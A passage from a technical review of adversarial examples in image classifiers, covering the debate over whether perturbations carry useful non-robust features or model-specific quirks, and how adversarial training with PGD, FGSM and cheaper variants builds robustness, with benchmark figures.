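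The proof assumes that images are nearly orthogonal, which real photographs are not. It also requires a perturbation budget that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which for large datasets is much smaller than the budgets people use.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, remove both restrictions. This second proof holds for any data distribution, budget and training time, and uses a single-step ℓ2 attack on the network itself. But it needs a very wide hidden layer, in which each neuron's weights barely change during training. The required width grows with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that square is 9.4 million, before counting the other factors. The condition seems stricter than necessary, since about 100 neurons were enough in their experiments with artificial 100-dimensional data.

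The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training inputs, plus a small remainder, and inputs similar to the attacked one get more weight. The main theorem compares the network trained on clean data with the one trained on perturbed data and random labels, using a simplified formula for each. By the theorem, the two networks classify an input $z$ the same way, with high probability, if both formulas have the same sign at $z$ and are far enough from zero there.

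Requiring the same sign nearly assumes the conclusion, so Kumano and colleagues give a condition on the data that guarantees the same sign. Roughly, $z$ should be consistently similar to the training inputs of one class and dissimilar to those of the other. More input dimensions always help meet the distance requirements, while a larger budget, more data and longer training help only up to a point. The theorem is about agreement between two networks, so if the clean network is wrong about $z$, the other will be wrong too.

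Both proofs treat the raw training images as the features. Kumano and colleagues concede that deep networks probably extract something more abstract, which a network with one hidden layer can't represent. The theory makes the phenomenon much less mysterious, but it doesn't predict how high the accuracy should be on CIFAR-10.

If the perturbation contains the class information, a network should be able to learn from it without the picture underneath. Kumano and colleagues tested this by adding perturbations with random targets to images of pure noise and training new networks on the results. The networks were trained on no real images, yet they classified 28% to 33% of ordinary MNIST digits and 26% to 30% of Fashion-MNIST pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike natural photographs for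 a network to learn anything from it that transfers.

### Medical images

Most of this evidence comes from a handful of standard datasets, but Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the random-target experiment on medical images. They used five collections from MedMNIST: PathMNIST (tissue samples), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, kept those the crafting model classified correctly, and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged and the new labels would look wrong.

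The learners did clearly better than guessing on the clean test images of all five collections. On PathMNIST the balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST it was 81.62%, compared with 50%. The second figure is harder to interpret because PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes. With two classes, random targets are uninformative only if the program can also pick the true class. If it can't, every label is the opposite of the true one, which makes the test harder to pass.

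Mouton and colleagues also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to train networks that rely mainly on robust features. These networks were more accurate than those that could learn only from perturbations, but less accurate than ordinary networks. They scored 76.08% on PathMNIST and 72.60% on OctMNIST, while ordinary networks scored 88.55% and 82.90%. Non-robust features therefore seem to add accuracy that robust features don't provide, though adversarial training also changes other things about a network.

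Blur, noise, compression and similar corruptions in the test images changed the ranking. On OctMNIST, the ordinary network fell to 27.72% and the adversarially trained one to 60.90%. On PathMNIST, they fell to 24.89% and 45.78%. The networks trained on target labels dropped to just above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. These corruptions are artificial, and none of the networks had trained on them, so the gap might be smaller for a hospital that prepares its model for noisy scans.

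## Are the perturbations features of the data or quirks of a model?

Both kinds of perturbation exist. At a budget such as 8/255, ordinary PGD mostly adds patterns that help classify new images, which is why a model can learn them from images whose labels look wrong. But researchers can also construct perturbations that fool one network and contain nothing useful for another model to learn about the task. They still disagree about how much of networks' vulnerability to attacks each kind explains, and about whether a pattern is a real feature if only networks trained in a certain way can use it.

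### Why attacks transfer between models

Ilyas and colleagues claim that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are sensitive to patterns that generalise to new images. Earlier explanations mostly treated these examples as a malfunction caused by overfitting, too little data or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If so, better training might remove the problem. But if the attack exploits useful patterns, training only for accuracy does not penalise a network for using them.

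In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the same group's later reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) base this claim on the target-label experiments, because models trained on perturbations of useless features would have learned nothing about ordinary images.

This account also explains why perturbations made for one network often fool another. Two networks trained on similar data probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features affects both. If the perturbation instead exploited an accident of one network's random starting weights, it should have no effect on a network with different weights.

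To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the permuted dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the perturbed images were also fooled more often. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result is what the theory predicts.

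### Replication, and a leak of visible features

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine these claims and published their comments together. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the overview of those comments, reports that two commentators who were sceptical at first independently rebuilt the target-label experiments and reproduced the effect.

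*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much of the learner's accuracy could come from faint traces of visible features. Goh trained a linear classifier to resist small perturbations and used its ten class scores as features. The robustness of linear features can be calculated exactly, so these are certain to be robust. Goh then fitted a new linear classifier to the perturbed datasets using only those ten features.

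With random targets, this classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the published figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, the ten robust features recover about a quarter of the learner's advantage over guessing. More complex robust features might recover more. On the permuted dataset, the same classifier scored 6.81%, below guessing, so visible traces don't explain the learner's accuracy in that experiment. Goh concludes that the permuted experiment is the better evidence for non-robust features.

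### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations without useful features. When PGD pushes a picture of a dog towards "airplane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is a real clue that other networks also use. Nakkiran tried to remove such shared clues and keep only what is specific to the crafting model $f$.

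The method needs ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same task from different random weights. The attack takes steps and projects as PGD does, but lowers this loss:

$$L(f, x', t) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term is low when the crafting model predicts the target $t$, and the second is low when the other ten networks still predict the original label $y$. A change that makes every network more likely to predict "airplane" lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack has to find changes that affect only $f$.

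Nakkiran then checked whether a newly trained network, not one of the ten, also predicted the target class. Finally, he trained a learner on images pushed towards the next class and labeled with that class. The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2.

| Attack | Fools the crafting model | Transfers to a new network | Learner gives the correct label | Learner gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
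| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble loss, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble loss, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fool the model used to craft them almost as often as PGD perturbations do, but they hardly transfer to other models. A model trained on cat images perturbed this way and labeled "deer" learns to classify cats as deer.

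The results with ordinary PGD are also less favourable to the features theory than the original ones. Engstrom and colleagues stress that their learner preferred the non-robust pattern to the visible content, and it gave the correct label far more often than the next class. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment, the learner gave the next class more often than the correct label. The preference evidently depends on the experimental setup, but the two experiments differ in budget, number of steps and architecture, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

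The learner could have failed for two reasons. The perturbations might contain no useful pattern of the target class. Or they might strengthen the original class's patterns, which then carry the wrong label, because the second term favors perturbations that make the picture look more like its original class to ten networks. Random targets can distinguish these explanations, because the original class's patterns then have no relation to the label and can't mislead the learner. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested random targets on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The learner reached 62.0% with ordinary PGD but only 11.3% with the ensemble loss, about the same as guessing, so there was almost nothing useful to learn from the ensemble-loss perturbations. With the permutation, the same change of loss lowered accuracy from 33.4% to 7.8%.

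### Where the quirks come from

The linear model from the previous sections, in which every coordinate equals $0.02y$ plus noise, shows how a quirk can arise. If a crafting model averages the label times the input over 1,000 examples, each of its weights is 0.02, which reflects the data, plus a random error of about 0.032. The error is typically the larger part. A second model trained on another 1,000 examples has the same 0.02 in every weight but different errors.

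Both models classify about 72% of clean inputs correctly. An ordinary attack on the first model follows the signs of its weights, and an attack on its quirks follows only the signs of its errors. With a budget of 0.03 they have these effects:

| Attack | First model's accuracy | Second model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 72% |
| Signs of the weights | 23% | 57% |
| Signs of the errors | 30% | 72% |

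The attack on the errors is nearly as strong as the ordinary one but doesn't transfer at all. An attacker can find the errors by averaging the weights of many models, which gives about 0.02 for every weight, and subtracting that average from the first model's weights. Nakkiran mentions a version of his attack that does much the same with gradients and reports that it works well for small budgets.

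When the targets are random, a new learner trained on many inputs with these quirk perturbations scores 50% on clean data, which is chance for two classes. When the target is always the opposite class, it scores about 27%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is also near chance for random targets and below chance when a permutation of the classes sets the targets.

Nakkiran also built a task whose data, he argues, have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. This is probably because the network can fit the wrong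 labels only by changing its output very steeply around individual images.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that other work had already proved that overfitting can cause them. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and make networks vulnerable, so fixing the malfunctions will not be enough. They add that Nakkiran's dataset fits their trend across architectures, since models don't learn from the perturbations that fail to transfer. By this point the two sides agree on nearly all the facts, and the remaining question is how common each kind of adversarial example is.

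### Recovering the crafting model from wrong labels

A different objection is that the learner only recovers the crafting model's behaviour, and that this doesn't require adversarial perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18, trained on these unaltered images with the first model's wrong labels, still classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

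The images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and used it to label Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on the labeled clothing classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. The similar control by Fowl and colleagues, which used house numbers, recovered far less accuracy, so the method works much better on some pairs of datasets than on others.

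Wallace's toy example is probably his best argument, because it removes useful features. He gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network to fit all of them, and attacked each point. A second network, trained on the attacked points with their wrong labels, gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. The random labels contained no pattern that could generalise, so the second network must have recovered part of the first one's decision boundary. The test did not measure accuracy on new data.

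Engstrom and colleagues answer that their result holds across architectures, so the learner can't be copying the crafting model's weights. At most it recovers the features that the crafting model uses, which is what they had proposed. For example, a mediocre network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs. The learner's features generalise only if the crafting model's features do.

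They also argue that Nakkiran's images rule out the stronger version of the objection, that any large set of images can teach a learner to classify ordinary images if the labels match the crafting model's predictions. The labels in his dataset match those predictions about 99% of the time, yet the learner fails on ordinary images.

Wallace's labels are a network's predictions, so they contain information about that network. In the target-label datasets, by contrast, the program chooses each label at random or by a fixed rule before the attack begins, so everything the learner finds out about the crafting model must come from the perturbations. Wallace shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but that doesn't explain what the perturbations in these datasets contain.

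### Faint patterns as pieces of visible ones

If the patterns are real, they might be statistical artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person sees, or small pieces of visible things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many are the latter, and call them "entangled" with robust features.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks on perturbed images labeled with the attack's target class, so that the networks learned mainly from the perturbations. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the perturbations had been unrelated to visible patterns, the networks should have done no better than chance.

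On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets classified 21% to 23% of the rebuilt images correctly, and those trained with a permutation classified 11% to 14% correctly. On the nine-group version of ImageNet, networks scored 24% to 31% with random targets and 22% to 24% with a permutation, compared with 11% for guessing. The permutation scores on CIFAR-10 are barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but any score above that is notable because the visible features should mislead these networks. The test also assumes that rebuilding an image removes its non-robust patterns, but Crawford and colleagues find that networks trained on images rebuilt this way still use non-robust features.

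The same experiments suggest that many of the features an ordinary network uses are specific to that network. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of images rebuilt from another ordinary ResNet-50, but 79.9% of images rebuilt from a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training with a tiny ℓ2 budget of 1/16. Springer and colleagues infer that slightly robust features are more widely shared, and that attacks on slightly robust networks should transfer better. In their tests, untargeted attacks transferred slightly better and targeted attacks dramatically better. Untargeted attacks became less successful again as the crafting model became more robust.

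### Other kinds of training

Every learner so far trained on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, propose that a real feature should also help networks that learn without them. They compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture.
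- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

They built one dataset from the features of an ordinary supervised network and one from those of an adversarially trained network. After training a network on a dataset with one of the four methods, they froze it, fitted a linear classifier to its output and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this by the accuracy that the same method achieves with ordinary training images, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the score:

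| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

With supervised training alone, non-robust features have a ratio of 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the low score comes from the self-supervised methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

Non-robust patterns seem to depend on the kind of training, since the gap also appears in reverse. Li and colleagues extracted patterns from a contrastive network and added them to random noise. Contrastive learners reached 60.02% on CIFAR-10 with these images, while supervised learners reached only 18.71%. Missing labels might explain the original comparison, because a self-supervised network never sees labels during its main training and has no particular reason to learn a faint pattern that only helps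 predict them. They don't explain the reverse result, because the supervised learners did see the labels.

Attacks follow the same division. They transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. But the division isn't absolute. An attack using the full contrastive loss lowered a contrastively trained network's classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which just pushed the network's internal description of the image away from the original, lowered it to 33.20%.

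These results weaken the idea that shared data alone explains transfer, since networks trained on the same pictures with different objectives share much less. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that some useful features might be learnable only by certain architectures. The results don't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition of "useful" covers only predicting the label.

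### Measuring how common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to sort individual adversarial examples into the two kinds. For each attacked network they trained four more with the same architecture and method but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' predicted probabilities. They then measured how far the attack moved this average:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{\text{distance between the average predictions for } x \text{ and } x'}{\text{typical distance for clean images of the two classes}}$$

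The Jensen-Shannon distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value of 1 means the attacked image differs from the original, to the other four networks, as much as a clean dog differs from a clean cat. A value near 0 means the attack affected only the network it was made for, and Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs".

The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10, using targeted PGD with 100 steps on CIFAR-10:

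| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network | Network trained with SAM | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, quirks are common at tiny perturbation budgets and almost absent at 8/255. In between, the share of quirks depends on the cutoff. At 3/255, it is 39.6% with a cutoff of 0.10 and 14.3% with a cutoff of 0.01.

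The measure is somewhat circular as a test of the features theory. It counts a perturbation as using features if it affects other networks, so it can't show that perturbations transfer because they use features. Crawford and colleagues therefore checked it against the failure of learners trained on non-transferring images, and against stability under the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples still produced the target class. Only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's loss did, and 85.7% went back to the original label.

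Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. It greatly reduced the share of quirks, but robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255 rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the shared features was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Engstrom and colleagues had predicted that removing quirks would not be enough to make a network robust, and these results support that for one way of removing them.

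### Predictions about training on perturbed data

In 2019, Nakkiran used the features theory to predict what a model would learn from perturbed images that keep their original labels. If a model learns the right answers from images pushed towards the next class and labeled with that class, then moving every label back by one should move its answers back by one. A model trained on the same images with their original labels should therefore classify cats as birds and dogs as deer. From the accuracy of the permuted experiment, he calculated that this would happen 43.7% of the time with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The mirrored mistakes that Fowl and colleagues found two years later confirm the direction of the effect, with a different permutation and a larger budget.

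If a learner only recovers the crafting model, the choice of images shouldn't matter much. It made little difference for digits and clothing, but it did matter for Nakkiran's images and for the CIFAR-10 perturbations that Kumano and colleagues added to pure noise. Their learners learned nothing from those perturbations.

Li and colleagues' results imply that perturbations made with a supervised network should have less effect on a self-supervised learner, whether they help or harm its learning. Their experiments cover the helpful case, but the harmful case matters more to people who perturb their photographs to keep companies from training on them.

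The measurements of Crawford and colleagues suggest that a model should learn less from a dataset made with a very small budget, because more of the perturbations are quirks. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in the original experiments is only a little above the average of 0.38 needed to change shared features, so some of those images probably contained little that a model could use. Fowl and colleagues found weaker effects at 4/255 than at 8/255, but any theory would predict that.

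The views differ most clearly about quirk perturbations saved with the original labels, a combination that Nakkiran did not try. In the linear model, a learner trained on such data would still classify about 73% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 13% after an ordinary attack and 87% without one. Under Yu and colleagues' shortcut account, the damage could be much worse if the quirks are easy to learn. Random crops and flips during training might destroy the quirks before the learner can use them, and the images would then do little harm.

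## Why does recomputing the perturbations during training make a model robust?

Recomputing the perturbations makes a model robust because it stops the model from relying on patterns that the attack can reverse. If the dataset is perturbed only once, the model can use the perturbations as clues to the labels. Adversarial training recomputes them against the model's current weights, so if the model starts to rely on a fragile pattern, the next attack reverses that pattern and the next update reduces the weight the model gives it. Features that no perturbation within the size limit can reverse keep their weight.

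### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on one image, and the outer minimisation is training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unmodified images, whereas adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause on each image within the budget. If that average is close to zero, almost no image has an allowed perturbation that fools the network, whichever attack someone uses.

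In adversarial training, the inner problem is to find a single perturbation for a network with fixed weights, and a few steps of PGD give a reasonable approximation. Data poisoning is also a two-level problem, but it is much harder because its inner problem is an entire training run.

### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. For each mini-batch, the program attacks the images while keeping the weights fixed, then updates the weights once on the attacked images with their original labels. Restarts are unnecessary because each image gets a new random starting point the next time it comes up.

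A model with two weights is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose a logistic regression model has both weights at 0.5 and receives the input (1, 0.1) with the label +1. The budget is 0.2. Both weights are positive, so the attack lowers both inputs by 0.2, to (0.8, −0.1). With a learning rate of 1, one update has these effects:

| Training | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 → 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
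| Adversarial | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.46 |

The first input is much larger than the budget, so its weight rises either way. The second input is smaller than the budget, so the attack can change its sign, and updates then lower its weight towards zero. If the weight drops below zero, the attack raises the second input to 0.3 instead, and the next update pushes the weight back up. Hayes found this back-and-forth in linear classifiers.

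The two-class model of Tao and colleagues, with its one strong feature and 40,000 weak ones, shows where this leads. With a budget of 0.02, the attack can reverse every weak feature but barely affects the strong one. A learner that minimises the worst-case loss therefore gives the weak features no weight at all. With unlimited data, the accuracies are:

| Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
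|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.7% | 9% |
| Weak features shifted once, by 0.02 against the label | 9% | about 0% |
| Perturbations recomputed for the current weights | 84.1% | 83.6% |

The learner in the last row has lost some clean accuracy because it no longer uses the weak features.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

The weight update treats the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. This ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, gives conditions under which ignoring this is correct. If $\delta^*$ is the only worst perturbation for the weights θ, then

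$$\nabla_\theta \Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The program can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient in the usual way. This works because the loss is flat at its peak, so a slight shift in the worst perturbation barely changes the loss. For example, suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the model's parameter and δ is the perturbation. The worst δ equals θ, and the loss there is θ²/2, whose derivative is θ. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the worst point.

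Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. One is that the theorem requires the loss to change smoothly with the weights, but many networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and so create sharp corners in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a corner. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that covers such functions.

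The theorem also requires the worst perturbation, but PGD finds only a local peak. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local peak is still the worst point in some smaller region, so the update helps against attacks confined to that region. This argument doesn't cover the rest of the perturbation budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that a wrong solution to the inner problem can give an update of zero, which halts training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, but says adversarial training seems to work well in practice.

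A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any one of them still gives an update that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample that holds at any learning rate. Mądry and colleagues showed that moving the weights along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that moving them the opposite way lowers it. But the tie can create a corner in the worst-case loss, where moving in either direction can raise it.

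For example, suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations are tied for the highest loss, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). The program finds the first and changes the weights by −0.1 times its gradient, which is (−0.1, −0.2). The loss for the first perturbation falls by about 0.5, but the loss for the second rises by about 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises. Using the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), would have lowered both losses by about 0.1.

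Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for such combined directions. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it computes gradients for several adversarial examples and finds the best weighted combination. On CIFAR-10 it was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early on. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values between layers, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why. The case for adversarial training therefore rests mainly on experiments.

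### The first results

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, and nearly all of that improvement later held up under AutoAttack.

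Attacks made without access to the network did less damage. The PGD-trained network classified 86.0% of the images correctly when the perturbations were computed on an ordinarily trained copy, almost as many as without an attack, and 64.2% when they were computed on another PGD-trained copy. Perturbations made for a robust network are evidently better at exploiting whatever weaknesses robust networks share.

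The MNIST results were much better. With a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 40 attack steps during training, the network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. FGSM alone had reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

MNIST may be a special case, though. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the robust network, they found that it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer made three copies of the picture with different brightness thresholds. If a threshold is well above 0.3, an attacker who can raise a black pixel by at most 0.3 can't get it past. This works well on digits, whose pixels are mostly pure black or white, but a colour photograph has no such gap between its pixel values. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand, PGD made it misclassify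 every test image, so thresholding was only part of the explanation.

### Why small networks collapse

To be robust, a network has to give the same answer everywhere in the box around each image. This generally takes a more complicated boundary between classes than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a series of networks, starting with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and doubling the size each time. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they put every image in the same class.

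A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no perturbation can raise it. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.30 by using the image, this constant prediction is the best solution to the min-max problem.

Above that point, extra size still helps, but less. On CIFAR-10, making the network's layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. Gupta and colleagues found that larger networks are also more robust after ordinary training, but they did not study adversarial training.

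### Why training on FGSM images can fail

Training with FGSM saves computation because it needs one attack gradient per image instead of seven, but the FGSM-trained network in the table classified none of the PGD images correctly. It also classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, which would not make sense if the perturbations only made the images harder to classify.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation in a single predictable step, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. This is called label leaking. A fixed perturbed dataset contains a similar clue, but in FGSM training that clue depends partly on the weights of the network being trained.

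Transferred attacks support this explanation. The FGSM-trained network scored 92.2% on FGSM images made with a separately trained copy of itself, but only 53.7% on FGSM images made with an ordinary network. It had learned to handle the patterns in FGSM images made with FGSM-trained networks, but was still vulnerable to other perturbations of the same size.

A network can also defeat FGSM by learning a loss that rises and then falls within the perturbation budget. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is δ(8 − δ) and the budget is 8. The gradient at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8, where the loss is 0. PGD with steps of 2 stops at δ = 4, where the loss is 16. Training on the FGSM image doesn't push the network to remove the peak at δ = 4.

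In catastrophic overfitting, training on single-step attacks works for a while and then fails abruptly. Accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero, sometimes within a single epoch, while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high, so someone who monitors only the single-step attack would not notice. The risk is lower with small budgets because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

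### Why it is expensive, and cheaper versions

An ordinary update takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Each attack step adds another of each, so training with seven attack steps per update takes about eight times as much computation. For 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, that means 40 million gradient computations instead of 5 million.

The factor of eight assumes that an attack gradient takes as much computation as a training gradient. An efficient program can use less, because the attack doesn't need the gradient with respect to the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count an attack step as equivalent to two forward passes and an ordinary update as equivalent to three. By that count, seven attack steps and an update take the equivalent of 17 forward passes instead of 3, or about 5.7 times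 as much computation. Their own setup uses ten steps and the TRADES loss, which is the loss on clean images plus a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack. It takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes, or nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of the extra computation by using the gradients from each backward pass to update both the weights and the pixels at once. The method repeats this several times on each mini-batch and trains for proportionally fewer epochs, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. The drawback is that each perturbation is based on slightly outdated weights.

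*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM but started each attack from a random point within the budget. This method needs only two gradients per image. It can still lead to catastrophic overfitting, so Wong and colleagues tested the network against PGD during training and stopped when its accuracy against PGD suddenly dropped.

Later work tries to prevent the collapse instead of stopping training before it happens. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. This keeps the loss close to linear, so a single step remains a good attack. In *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024) vary the network's internal features around each attacked image and train on the most harmful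 variations. They report that this greatly reduces catastrophic overfitting in single-step training with modest extra computation.

RobustBench lists these results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack:

| Method | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Free (Shafahi and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
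| Fast (Wong and colleagues) | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Gradient penalty (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% |

The methods that use less compute come within three percentage points of the original PGD training, two of them with a smaller network. But that baseline is old, and a ResNet-18, about the same size as the smaller network, has since reached 52.48% without extra data.

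### Robust accuracy today

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was 73.71%, achieved by the largest 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 93.68%. MeanSparse, a later modification of that model, scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack but 73.10% under a version of the attack adapted to the component MeanSparse adds.

On ImageNet, where the benchmark uses a budget of 4/255, the best networks had passed 55% by 2023. The figures for the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes but the attacker has half the budget.

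Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from additional training images, most of them from image generators. RobustBench has several entries for the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, with different data:

| Training data | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 57.14% |
| With extra real photographs | 2020 | 65.87% |
| With 1 million generated images | 2021 | 64.20% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 66.10% |
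| With 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 70.69% |

The training methods also changed between these entries, so the increase of 13.6 percentage points isn't due to the data alone. But image quality seems to matter more than quantity, since the last entry uses half as many images as the one before it.

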